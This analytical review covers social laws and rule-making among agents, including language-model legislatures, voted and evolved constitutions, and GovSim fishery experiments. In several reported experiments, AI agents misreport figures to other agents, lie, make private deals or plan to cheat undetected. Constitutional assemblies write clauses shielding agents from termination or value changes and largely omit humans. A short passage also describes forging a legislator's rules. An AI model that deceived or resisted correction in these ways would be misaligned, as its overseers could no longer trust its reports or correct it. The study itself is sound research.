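These results concern the hardest cases, and a designer who works in advance can let a computer search for days. Some cases are much easier. Shoham and Tennenholtz found a fast method for agents made up of separate components, such as the positions of a robot and its arm, if only a few laws affect each component. Tennenholtz found a fast method for games in which one agent has far fewer options than the other.

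A static law forbids the same actions whenever the same situation arises. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, give an example in which no static law works. A producer makes one item at a time, and two customers keep asking for it. The designer wants it always to be possible for each request to succeed, and also wants every request to succeed eventually. When both customers are waiting, there are only three static laws to choose from:

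- The producer may not serve the first customer, who then never gets an item.
- The producer may not serve the second customer, who then never gets one.
- The producer may serve either, and could go on serving the same one forever.

A dynamic law can solve the problem by keeping track of whose turn it is or by putting the customers in a queue. But finding a dynamic law is EXPTIME-complete, which means that the time needed for the hardest cases grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Mathematicians have proved that no fast method exists for this problem, whereas one might still be found for NP-complete problems. Huang and colleagues still consider their result encouraging because it limits how many different sets of rules a dynamic law may need to switch between, so a search for such a law will always end.

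### Why advance design suits closed systems

*A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) describes unconditional obedience as a basic assumption of research on social laws since Shoham and Tennenholtz, and calls relaxing this assumption an urgent problem. As Zlotkin and Rosenschein put it, agents in this research follow the laws because their designers built them to, whether or not obeying benefits the agents. The assumption is reasonable in a closed system, such as a warehouse where one company owns all the robots, but in an open system each agent's owner decides whether it obeys.

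The agents then play a game in which each chooses whether to obey. *Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) describes two agents that want the same resource, which only one can hold at a time. A law requires whoever holds it to pass it on. The table gives each agent's gain compared with having no law, with agent 1's gain first.

| | Agent 2 obeys | Agent 2 disobeys |
|---|---|---|
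| Agent 1 obeys | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 disobeys | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |

If both obey, they take turns and both benefit. But each would do better by keeping the resource while the other still hands it over. Mutual obedience is the only one of the four outcomes that isn't a Nash equilibrium. Ågotnes and colleagues also proved that it is NP-complete to determine whether a system has a law that all agents have reason to obey if the others do.

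Open systems cause problems even when all the agents are well-intentioned. The second traffic law works only if each robot can see its neighbours, so one newcomer without sensors could cause a collision. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledged that it can be impossible to design laws in advance when the agents are unknown or change, and they left open how much damage disobedient agents could do.

A new agent may not know the system's current norms. Huang and colleagues found that a computer can efficiently check whether the agent will eventually learn them however it behaves. If some behaviour would prevent it from learning them, it is much harder to determine whether the agent could still do so by choosing its actions well.

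Other newcomers know the rules but do not intend to follow them. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008), in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, cite an online world in which troublemakers created throwaway characters to scam other players. Established players became suspicious of all new characters, including honest ones. Sanctioning a character has little effect on a player who already plans to abandon it.

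### An agent that makes the rules

A legislator agent can respond to the sensorless robot or the throwaway characters once they appear, but while the system is running it must make decisions that a designer working in advance could make more slowly or skip.

A legislator first has to decide whether a new norm is worth having. Boella and colleagues point out that agents have to process, communicate, maintain and enforce every norm, so a system should adopt norms only when it needs them and drop them when it no longer does. They add that a rise in violations is typically a reason to change or remove a norm instead of enforcing it more strictly. This is sensible advice for an outdated norm, but if a legislator always followed it, agents that disliked a norm could get it removed by all breaking it.

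The legislator also needs information that the agents may want to hide. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it has to know that a lone defector gets 5 to work out that the sanction should be 2. If the agents convince it that the figure is 4, it will set the sanction at 1, and defecting will still yield 4 while cooperating yields 3. The legislator must also predict how agents will adapt to a new norm, because a ban on one kind of selfish behaviour may make another kind more attractive.

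Attacks on a legislator can also do more damage than attacks on a negotiation. An attacker who takes over the legislator can write the rules for everybody, while taking over one negotiator in the social delegation cycle gives only a veto, which can block an agreement but can't impose one. Easier attacks include sending the legislator false complaints from throwaway accounts and issuing rules in its name.

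### Recognising an issuer's right to make norms

An agent that receives a new rule needs a way to judge where it came from. In Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum's account, the agent first checks whether the rule is based on a norm it already recognises. If it isn't, the agent checks whether the issuer is entitled to issue norms and isn't serving only a private interest.

An agent can satisfy the condition about private interest without knowing what the rule is for or how it helps the group, as long as it doesn't think the rule is good only for the issuer. The condition also limits the issuer's authority, because even an issuer with the right to make norms may make only those that aim at the general interest. Suppose the housemates' kitchen manager keeps all the fines for herself. They may still recognise the washing-up rule as a norm, since it keeps the kitchen clean, but they probably won't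 recognise a fine for leaving a teaspoon out.

Recognising a norm is different from accepting it. On this account, an agent accepts a norm only if it expects fulfilling the norm to help it achieve one of its own goals. That goal may be to avoid punishment, so a legislator can get agents to accept a norm by imposing a large enough sanction. This doesn't make them recognise the norm, because the size of a sanction doesn't affect whether the issuer was entitled to impose it.

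Both conditions depend on what the agent believes, so they offer limited protection against fraud. A forged rule can meet them if it looks official and the forger hides the motive, and a false rumour can make an honest legislator's rule fail them. A digital signature would help an agent confirm who issued a rule, but it wouldn't establish that the issuer had the right to issue it. Boella and van der Torre complain that the account leaves unclear what it means for a norm to be good for the group at large, and their own model fills this gap with merging operators.

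### A legislature made of language models

*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a legislator to a simulated town with one company and three labourers. The company wants profit and can cut wages, demand overtime or spend less on safety. The labourers' welfare depends on their cash, hours and wages, and on the company's spending on safety. The labourers can negotiate, sue, protest, strike or damage property. Each agent acts twice a month for four simulated months. The agents, the court and the legislator run on DeepSeek-Chat, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed.

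In the main version, the town starts without laws. The labourers can still sue, but the court can punish only what a law forbids, so the company ignores the first lawsuits. At fixed intervals, the legislature collects the disputes, especially those where the court found no applicable law. It then judges whether the existing laws adequately protect the agents who sued, and can add, change or remove laws.

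The legislature began to close loopholes in the second month. Each time, the company looked for another legal way to exploit the labourers, which Wang and colleagues call a "cat-and-mouse" dynamic. When a legislature makes rules in response to disputes, somebody has to suffer from each loophole and go to court before the legislature hears about it. After the legislature had dealt with the most common loopholes, the labourers' welfare settled at a higher level than in a town with no legal system.

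| Setting | Labourers' welfare | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No legal system | 58.75 | 11.80 |
| Laws develop from nothing | 67.52 | 7.21 |
| Basic labour laws from the start, suing is expensive | 69.63 | 9.46 |
| Basic labour laws from the start, suing is free | 74.72 | 7.35 |

Labourers in the town without a legal system did slightly better at first, because their strikes and protests forced the company to make small concessions. The company then tried to break up the protests by offering bonuses to some of the labourers. It did this eight times in six runs, and in seven of those cases fewer than two labourers kept protesting. The three labourers would have been stronger together, but they had no way to bind one another to a common position.

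Welfare was highest in a town that began with some labour laws and could revise them later, which suggests that advance design and a legislator work well together. But Wang and colleagues ran each setting only six times, and the differences in welfare were small compared with the variation.

The evidence on corruption is clearer. In one setting, any judgment or new law that favoured the labourers had a 70% chance of being reversed in the company's favour. The company's lawsuits rose from an average of 0.8 per run to 4.3, while the labourers' fell from 7 to 3.7. The company used the law to suppress its opponents, and the labourers turned to protest and sabotage. This fits the idea that agents stop recognising rules that serve a private interest, although a simpler explanation is that suing no longer helped them. Wang and colleagues built the corruption into the simulation, so the experiment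 doesn't show how easily the company could have corrupted the legislature by itself.

The results also may not carry over well to people, or even to other models. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave language models the profiles of people from four countries and put them in a barroom confrontation. For one country, Llama 3.3 chose assault in 36% of cases and Qwen 2.5 in 0.01%. The country's recorded assault rate is also 0.01%, but that figure covers the whole population, not just people in such confrontations. The town experiment used only one model, so another might have produced a more ruthless company or more patient labourers.

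The legislature wrote the laws, but Wang and colleagues chose their purpose, like the designer who chooses *e*. They decided that the legislature should protect agents who brought disputes, and they measured success by the labourers' welfare. Their procedure also affected whose problems the legislature heard about, because a legislature that learns from lawsuits won't hear from people who can't afford to sue. When suing was expensive, labourers had to pay a fee and miss work to file a lawsuit. They spent more of their turns doing their normal jobs, 19 on average compared with 14.2 when suing was free, and their welfare was lower.

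## Rules agreed by AI agents compared with rules found by outside search

A designer who can run a simulation many times can have a program try one set of rules after another and keep the best. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* to find a constitution, a set of rules written in ordinary language that all the agents are instructed to follow. Three of the researchers then compared constitutions found this way with ones that the agents chose by vote.

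### A grid world with eliminations

Six agents spend 40 turns on a 6-by-6 grid. All run on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025 that is well behind today's best. Three agents form a team that needs 150 units of wood to build a shelter. The other three need 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. Each agent sees only its own square and the eight around it. It can take one action per turn, such as moving, gathering, depositing what it carries, sending a message, trying to steal from another agent or attacking one. An attack kills its target a quarter of the time.

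Every ten turns, a part of the program called the Overseer eliminates the agent that has deposited the least, so at most two of the six are left at the end. Because survival depends on rank, an agent can save itself by harming a rival as well as by working harder.

Kumar and colleagues rate each run with a Stability Score:

score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

Productivity is the average share of the two building projects that the teams complete. Survival is the share of agents alive at the end. Conflict is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1. A negative total score counts as zero. With two survivors out of six, the highest possible score is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

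Kumar and colleagues justify the three parts of the score with moral philosophy. Productivity stands for the total good, survival for the protection of the worst-off, and conflict for harm to others. But the Overseer removes four agents however well everyone behaves, so the survival term adds the same 0.1 for every group whose members don't kill one another. It therefore can't reward a constitution for protecting the weak. The researchers also write that the society fails if all the survivors come from one team, but the score doesn't include this condition.

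### Thirty rounds of revision

The search began with a constitution that told agents to sabotage the other team, hoard resources and put themselves first. This constitution scored zero. In each of 30 iterations, a language model received an existing constitution with its score, productivity and conflict rate, and wrote a revision, which the program tested in two simulations. The program kept three separate populations of ten constitutions to avoid settling too early on one idea. Every five iterations, it copied the best fifth of each population into the next population.

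Removing the aggression raised the score only to about 0.1. By iteration 18, agents had a rule to head for whatever their team lacked most, and the score reached 0.517. The best constitution appeared at iteration 23 with a rule called "Deposit First", which requires an agent carrying something its team needs to hand it in at once. The constitution has seven rules in strict order of priority. It scored 0.577 during the search and averaged 0.556 over ten runs.

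| Constitution | Score | Productivity | Conflict | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile rules | 0.000 | 26% | 100% | 10.2% |
| "Helpful, harmless, honest" | 0.249 | 30% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Written once by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0% | 0.9% |

The agents with the "helpful, harmless, honest" rules spent most of their time talking. For example, one agent carrying wood announced where it had found the wood instead of depositing it, because it took honesty to mean sharing information. The evolved rules made each agent's next move easy to predict, so the agents had less need to talk.

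The comparison puts the other constitutions at a disadvantage. "Helpful, harmless, honest" is a set of general principles that wasn't designed for this game. Claude wrote its rules in one attempt, and although Kumar and colleagues say that it was given the objective, the prompt they print describes the game without mentioning the score and includes a statement that there is no explicit winner. The search, by contrast, received the score after every attempt, and the last evolved rule even gives "protects score" as a reason to avoid conflict. The gap between 0.332 and 0.556 therefore shows how much feedback helps, but not whether a person or a model with the same feedback would do worse than the search.

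The search also depended on luck. Three searches with a single population ended at 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536, and two with three populations reached 0.530 and 0.577. The worst of the five got stuck on rules that had agents sending messages all the time.

Kumar and colleagues tried 27 combinations of weights and found that the evolved rules always scored higher than the "helpful, harmless, honest" ones. Neither group had any conflict and both had the same survival rate, so any positive weight on productivity was bound to give this ranking. A more demanding check would have changed what the score measures, for example by adding how evenly the work was shared.

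The printed settings are also inconsistent with the reported productivity. With one elimination every ten turns, the agents have at most 180 actions between them, and each act of gathering yields one unit, but completing 91% of both projects would take around 270 units. The simulation must have used other settings, so the productivity figures are a better guide to how the constitutions rank than to how much the agents built.

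### Voted rules and imposed rules

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared three conditions: no constitution, one that the agents voted for, and an evolved one that the researchers imposed. They used the same model, again with six agents in two teams, in three environments:

- A longer version of the grid world, with 80 turns.
- A public goods game of 40 rounds with ten tokens per agent per round and a multiplier of 1.5. An agent could also pay one token to take three from another.
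- A trading game of 40 rounds, in which each agent had its own stock of goods and a private list of goods to collect.

The Overseer operated in all three, removing the poorest agent in the public goods game and the agent furthest from completing its list in the trading game. Each condition had ten runs per environment, for 90 runs in all. Another 90 tested different multipliers in the public goods game, bringing the total to 180.

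The voting agents started without any rules, while the evolved constitutions were complete from the first turn. Every ten turns, each voting agent could propose up to two amendments, and an amendment passed if more agents voted for it than against. Niranjani and colleagues call this deliberation, but they switched off the debate stage, so the agents voted without discussing the proposals.

| Average score | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
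|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The evolved rules clearly beat the voted ones in the grid world and the public goods game. Voted rules were better than no rules in the public goods game, but the difference between them in the grid world was not statistically significant. In trading, none of the differences was significant. A good trade depends on what two particular agents have and want, so a general rule can't help much. Even the evolved trading rules were vague, advising agents, for example, to "consider rejecting" an offer that doesn't fit.

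The grid-world game now lasted 80 turns, but the Overseer still removed an agent every ten turns, and the paper's appendix shows that no agent survived in any run. Even so, the evolved rules earned a Stability Score of 0.458, because the agents had completed 92% of their building work before they died out.

The seven evolved rules probably come from the same search as those in the earlier paper, since they have the same names and nearly the same wording, so they aren't a second discovery of good grid-world rules. Niranjani and colleagues also report the evolved constitution that had the highest average in the ten comparison runs. The voted rules weren't selected this way, since every constitution the agents adopted counted towards their average.

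### When contributing destroys value

Under the evolved constitution for the public goods game, each agent should contribute all ten tokens, spend one token punishing a player who gave less, and announce that it will contribute in full. The search found these rules for a multiplier of 1.5. Niranjani and colleagues then imposed them unchanged in games with lower multipliers, while the voting agents wrote new rules for each game.

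| Multiplier | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

With a multiplier of 0.75, agents who each contribute ten tokens get only 7.5 back. Keeping the tokens is therefore best for each agent and for the group, so there is no longer a social dilemma. The agents with the evolved rules kept contributing and lost a quarter of their income every round.

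The scores in the last column stay steady despite this loss because productivity is a relative measure. It is the agents' average wealth divided by what full contribution would have earned them, which falls from 15 tokens per round to 7.5 as the multiplier falls. An agent that always contributes therefore has the same productivity at both multipliers, although it earns half as much at the lower one. Because of the eliminations, the average agent plays 30 of the 40 rounds, so full contribution gives a productivity of 0.75 and a score of 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.475. The evolved rules scored very close to this at every multiplier, which shows that the agents obeyed them almost perfectly.

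Niranjani and colleagues conclude that, unlike imposed rules, voted rules adapt to the incentives. But agents without rules also did better than those with imposed rules at 0.75. Most of the voting agents' advantage came from being free to keep their tokens, and voting itself added only 0.023. Agents following a one-line rule to contribute nothing would have scored 0.6.

The experiment also compares rules written for the current game with rules written for a different one. A designer who knew the game had changed could run the search again. Outdated rules are more dangerous when the designer doesn't notice the change, especially if the agents are so obedient that violations don't rise. Niranjani and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by starting with evolved rules and letting the agents amend them. They haven't tested this, though the simulated town in *Law in Silico* did best with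 a similar combination of initial laws and later revision.

### Did the voters leave out punishment?

Niranjani and colleagues say that no group of voting agents proposed punishment in 30 runs, and that this explains much of the gap in scores. But their table of typical voted rules includes a "5% penalty for contributions below threshold", and the appendix shows that 29 of the 30 final constitutions contained some kind of penalty.

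The appendix therefore narrows the claim to costly punishment by peers, in which one agent gives up something to reduce another's payoff. None of the 30 constitutions had a rule like this. But the count comes from a keyword search of the final constitutions, so it may miss proposals that the agents rejected. The trading game also had no action for punishing anyone, so such a rule would have made sense in at most 20 runs.

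The researchers attribute the gap to a self-governing group's reluctance to sanction its own members. This is unlikely, because 29 constitutions included penalties. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a different simulation, in which agents sharing a fishery wrote laws to remove members and then voted those laws down, which suggests that any reluctance may appear later.

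A simpler explanation is that the voters expected somebody else to enforce their rules. The rules mention automatic deductions, a redistribution pool and an emergency relief fund, but the program contained nothing to carry these out, and the prompt that invited proposals did not explain this. The agents only read the rules and decided whether to comply, so nobody collected the 5% penalty. The evolved rules, by contrast, named actions that an agent could take, such as contributing ten tokens or punishing a particular player.

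Costly punishment may still have been what was missing, but the evidence for this is weak. The appendix reports that agents spent nothing on punishment in any of the public goods runs, but its own figures contradict this. With a multiplier of 1, the pool returns what the agents put in, so contributions can't change their total wealth and productivity should always be 0.75. In the first run without rules, it was 0.643. That run's score was 0.416, below the roughly 0.422 given by 0.5 × 0.643 + 0.1. Punishment would explain both shortfalls. Each token spent on it destroys four tokens of wealth, one from the punisher and three from the target, and both figures fit if the agents spent about 64 of the game's 2,400 tokens on punishment.

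The same calculation for all the runs with this multiplier gives the following averages:

| Condition | Estimated tokens spent on punishment per game |
|---|---|
| No rules | 58 |
| Voted rules | 11 |
| Evolved rules | Almost none |

If these estimates are right, the agents punished one another most when they had no rules, and this made them poorer. Under the evolved constitution, they rarely had to punish anyone because nearly everyone contributed in full. The threat of punishment may have led them to contribute, or the instruction to contribute ten tokens may have been enough. Running the game again without the punishment rule would help show which explanation is right, but Niranjani and colleagues don't report such a test.

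Other experiments give reason to doubt that punishment works for language models as it does for people. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran a public goods game in which agents could reward as well as punish. People in a similar experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, but every model tested rewarded more often than it punished. The most cooperative model, Llama 3.3, punished about once for every 17 rewards and still contributed as much as people did.

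*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of an older model, Qwen 2.5, in groups of four. The option to punish raises people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it lowered these agents' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens. At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Teo warns that this pattern was unstable and that the program counted unreadable answers as decisions not to punish. Although the models were also small, the results suggest that the option to punish is of little use unless agents also have a rule about whom to punish, like the one in the evolved constitution.

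### One score for two methods

The search optimised the same score that Niranjani and colleagues later used to judge both methods. The model that revised the constitutions was given the full formula, including its weights. The voting agents' printed instructions listed stability, cooperation, survival and productivity as things to consider, but didn't include the formula. The search should therefore be expected to do better on this score, because it optimised it directly.

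Low scores for voted rules could mean that the agents were bad at writing rules, but the agents may also have been writing them for a different goal. Half of their 30 constitutions included redistribution, and one from the public goods game promised a grant to any player whose wealth fell below a fifth of the average. The score does not measure equality, so a rule that made the poorest member safer would not raise it, even if the rule worked, because the Overseer would still eliminate somebody.

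The researchers chose the score, the weights and the Overseer, so the agents did not negotiate the joint goal in either condition. The voting agents took part only in the second and third steps of the social delegation cycle, negotiating norms and accepting them. The voted rules have some claim to legitimacy because most of the agents bound by a rule had voted for it. The evolved rules have a better claim to coherence because they turn the goal into duties that achieve it, at least while the game stays the same.

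### Voting for one's own proposal

The voting stage has its own problems. *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) studied it with ten open models and four legal problems about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. The agent whose proposal won received ten points. If the vote was tied or all the agents voted for themselves, the reward was five points each.

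In groups of ten different models, the vote produced a winner in 90 of the 120 rounds. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of them and Llama 2 won 16, while Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won one each. Hota and Jokinen didn't assess whether the winning rules were good, and they warn that a high win rate doesn't indicate sound legal reasoning.

Alliances in the mixed groups were loose. Agents changed their vote from one round to the next 72% of the time, and returned a vote to an agent that had just supported them in only 16% of cases, compared with 45% in groups of five copies of the same model. Agents in the same-model groups also voted for themselves more often, with Llama 2 doing so 87% of the time. Hota and Jokinen conclude that mixing models makes agents less insular.

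Group size could account for part of this, because the mixed groups had ten members and the others five. An agent voting at random would choose itself 10% of the time in the larger groups and 20% in the smaller ones. Hota and Jokinen also report that voting links were more than twice as dense among copies, at 0.25 compared with 0.11. Both figures follow from group size, because one vote per agent divided by the number of possible links gives 5/20 for five agents and 10/90 for ten.

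The scoring system also discouraged agreement. If all ten agents always voted for themselves, each would earn five points per round. When one proposal wins, the agent that proposed it gets ten points and the others get nothing, an average of one point each. An agent that stopped voting for itself while the rest continued would only let another agent win. Universal self-voting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and it earns the group many more points than agreeing on a law. Most of the models in mixed groups voted for themselves only 15% to 33% of the time, so they were not simply maximising their points.

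### Constitutional assemblies

In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) gave agents the more open task of writing a constitution for a nation of AI agents in a virtual world. They held 40 sessions with models from six families. In each session, a single model played all the characters, including an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian, a communitarian, an expert on digital rights and a neutral secretary. Half of the sessions also included an authoritarian character called the Hegemon.

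The debaters first wrote proposals separately, then commented on an anonymized list of them and gave their final arguments. The secretary drafted a constitution, and the debaters voted on each point. The 40 drafts contained 627 clauses, which the researchers sorted into 11 themes.

All 40 drafts prohibited "digital slavery", and most protected agents from arbitrary termination, guaranteed them a minimum of computing power and required due process. Some of this overlap came from the task, which required the agents to cover rights, obligations, red lines and protections for vulnerable groups. The guarantee of computing power was more clearly the agents' own idea.

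Beyond the core, the clauses differed by model family. Half of the clauses from Z-AI's model concerned freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12% from OpenAI's. Red lines and harm accounted for about 20% of the clauses from DeepSeek's and Google's models and about 8% from Mistral's and Z-AI's. Whoever chooses the model for an assembly therefore has considerable influence over the constitution, even without proposing any clauses.

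The procedure also affected how much each debater contributed. The digital rights expert supplied 36% of the traceable clauses, while the other regular debaters supplied around 15% each. Ricaud and Galushko attribute this to the speaking order, since the program always started with the expert, whose file came first alphabetically. The expert was also the only regular debater with reference documents to consult, which may have helped.

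The Hegemon made no measurable difference to the themes of the drafts. Some models hardly played the role. Mistral's Hegemon approved every clause, while Z-AI's voted against 94% of them. Even a determined opponent had only one vote in six, and the 627 clauses analysed come from drafts that the secretary wrote before the vote. The votes show how much the characters disagreed, but they did not determine the content of those drafts.

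Like the voted rules in the public goods game, many clauses relied on institutions that didn't exist. Of the 86 clauses about ending an agent's existence, only 18 specified who could do it. Another 27 required something like a fair hearing without naming anyone to hold it. The assemblies also missed problems specific to AI. Several clauses required an agent's consent before anyone changed its values or restored an earlier version of it, but none addressed whether that consent would still bind the agent that existed afterwards.

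Humans appeared in only 13 of the 40 constitutions. The task described a world that belonged to the agents and didn't ask for rules about people. Even when the description said that humans could enter this world, fewer than half of the drafts mentioned them. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that the instructions must require accountability to humans, so whoever convenes the assembly is responsible for including it. They leave open who should decide what an assembly debates.

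## A shared fishery under majority vote, elected leaders and a dictator

Unlike the clauses written by the constitutional assemblies, the rules for a shared lake affect the agents who live under them, because a catch limit that is too generous leaves them all without fish. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulated lake called GovSim to test whether language models can look after a common resource. Other researchers have since added elected leaders, binding votes and a dictator, so several ways of setting rules have now been tested on much the same problem.

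### How the lake works

The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month five agents privately decide how much to catch, and afterwards they see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock drops below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again. Otherwise a run lasts 12 months.

When the lake is full, the five agents can take 50 tons a month in total, because the 50 tons they leave will double to 100. If each agent takes 12 tons instead of 10, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the agents empty the lake in the third. Agents that keep to 10 tons catch 120 each over the year, while agents that take everything at once get 20 each. But each agent gains by taking a little more, since it keeps all of the extra catch and shares the later loss with the other four. This makes the fishery a social dilemma, like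 the public goods game.

The best of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 53% of runs. Most of the others exhausted it within two months. When the researchers removed the discussions between agents, the more successful models overused the resource by 22%. Survival time rose by four months on average when the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the stock shrank. Piatti and colleagues see this as moral reasoning based on what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave the agents the exact limit, so the improvement may have come simply from not having to calculate it.

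An agreement reached by talking is also fragile. When a greedy newcomer who hadn't seen the earlier months joined four established agents, GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53% to 33%.

### Electing a leader every month

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compared groups that had no leader, a fixed leader or a leader elected each month. They used three models from 2024 and 2025, mostly in groups of eight, and shortened the game to six months. They also made the lake less predictable by multiplying the remaining fish by a random factor between 1 and 3 instead of always doubling them.

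The researchers gave each leader or candidate one of four characters. An altruistic leader puts the others first, and a prosocial one wants everybody, itself included, to do well. An individualistic leader cares only about its own catch, and a competitive one also wants to beat the others. The remaining agents had no special character.

In a group of eight with elections, each month goes as follows:

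1. Four candidates publish agendas that set out their principles, catch quotas and plans for enforcement.
2. The other four agents vote. The candidate with the most votes wins, and chance decides a tie.
3. All eight agents read the winner's agenda and privately choose their catches.
4. The leader alone sees the true catches and writes a report on them.
5. The leader opens a discussion about what to do next.

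The leader can't make anyone keep to the quota. It doesn't choose the joint goal either. The instructions for writing an agenda already set that goal, which is for the community to survive, catch as much as it can and share the fish fairly, so the candidates compete over norms.

The private figures let the leader mislead the others, at least until they see the true catches later. In half of the runs, the researchers told the agents that they could conceal or manipulate information. In one of these runs, the eight agents had tried to take 144 tons from a lake that held only 100. The competitive leader doubled the 100 before subtracting 144 and reported that 56 tons were left, when the lake was in fact empty. Faulkner and colleagues treat this as a false reassurance, but the leader had listed every catch correctly, so it may just have done the steps in the wrong order.

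Candidates who lost an election could still negotiate the quota with the elected leader. In one discussion, Julia, an altruistic leader, proposed a quota of 4.1 tons each. Jack, an individualist who had caught 20 tons the month before, asked for 6, and several voters supported him. Julia raised her offer to 5 tons and then to 5.5, about three quarters of the way to Jack's figure.

### Did the election help?

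Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised welfare (the group's total catch) by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% compared with having no leader. Compared with all the fixed leaders taken together, the gains were 16.7% and 35.5%.

The paper also gives separate results for eight combinations of model, group size and honesty instruction. Simple averages over these eight give smaller gains over leaderless groups, of about 43% in welfare and 58% in survival time. They also allow a comparison with fixed leaders of each character:

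| Leadership | Total catch (tons) | Months survived (out of 6) | Equality of catches (1 = equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 3.0 | 0.78 |
| Elected | 172 | 4.7 | 0.74 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 188 | 5.5 | 0.92 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 170 | 5.3 | 0.88 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 141 | 2.6 | 0.81 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |

Groups with a fixed prosocial leader did better than groups with elections on all three measures. They caught more fish in seven of the eight combinations, though by less than a ton in one of those seven. Elected leaders did better than fixed leaders on average because the fixed leaders included competitive ones, whose groups usually emptied the lake in the first month.

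The election therefore seems to have helped mainly by selecting cooperative leaders. In groups with one candidate of each character, prosocial and altruistic candidates won nearly all the votes, and competitive candidates often got none. The choice was easy because the selfish candidates revealed their characters in their agendas, even though the researchers had told candidates to keep them private. One individualist wrote that it would look for ways to bend the rules "without getting caught". A candidate that wrote a prosocial agenda and then fished competitively would be a harder test.

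The comparison may still be unfair to elections, because the groups had different members. A group with a fixed prosocial leader had seven ordinary agents, while a group with elections had four candidates, and the selfish ones kept fishing after they lost. With GPT-4o under honest instructions, competitive candidates in the mixed groups took about 11 tons a month and prosocial ones under 5. This would also explain why catches were less equal under elections. A cleaner experiment would keep the same eight agents and choose the leader by vote in some runs and at random in others, but none of the three arrangements does this.

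A designer who knows which agent is prosocial could appoint it as leader. Elections are more useful when the designer doesn't know. Faulkner and colleagues make the same point, arguing that elections reduce the risk of being stuck with a bad leader.

### When the candidates are all alike

If elections help by selecting better leaders, they should help little when no candidate is better than the others. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. Five copies of the same model played a public goods game under a manager, who saw every contribution and could spend tokens to reward or punish individual agents. Some groups kept one manager, some held an election every five rounds, and some rotated the post. Fixed managers worked best, followed by elected ones and then rotating ones.

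In groups of identical models, the candidates were copies of each other, so an election couldn't improve on a fixed appointment. These groups kept their manager in all 27 elections. Groups that mixed models from different companies changed manager in 8.3% of elections, mostly switching back and forth between two models.

Elections can also change how the candidates behave. Two of the six models offered other agents private deals when the manager's job was unpaid, and five did when it paid five tokens a round.

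A leader's powers may matter more than how it got the post. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) made one of four agents a king, who moves last and can take everything the others leave in a shared pool. Across six models, groups of equals preserved the pool for 12 rounds in 90% of runs, while groups with a king did so in 23%. The figure fell to 13% when the king also told the others the size of the pool and could lie about it. GPT-4o was the most restrained king. It preserved the pool in all five runs when it couldn't misreport the size and in three out of five when it could.

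### Laws written as code

Gregory Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends the GovSim lake and lets agents pass binding laws. Faulkner's leaders could only recommend quotas, and Borah's king could take from the pool but not make rules. In Rehm's version, five agents fish for 12 rounds. Rehm also added a food requirement. Each agent needs 7 tons a round, from its catch or its savings, and starves if it falls short.

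After fishing and talking, each agent may propose a law, written as a short computer program. A law can change catch limits, fines, savings, the common treasury or the list of members. The simulation first runs the law on a copy of the game and returns it to its author for correction if it breaks a technical rule. The voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and runs every round until the agents repeal it, so nobody has to remember to enforce it. In the public goods game, by contrast, agents voted for a 5% penalty that nobody collected.

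Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs of each in every setting. In three versions of the lake, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving was:

| Version | Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Five agents need | Without laws | With laws by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
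| Duress | Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

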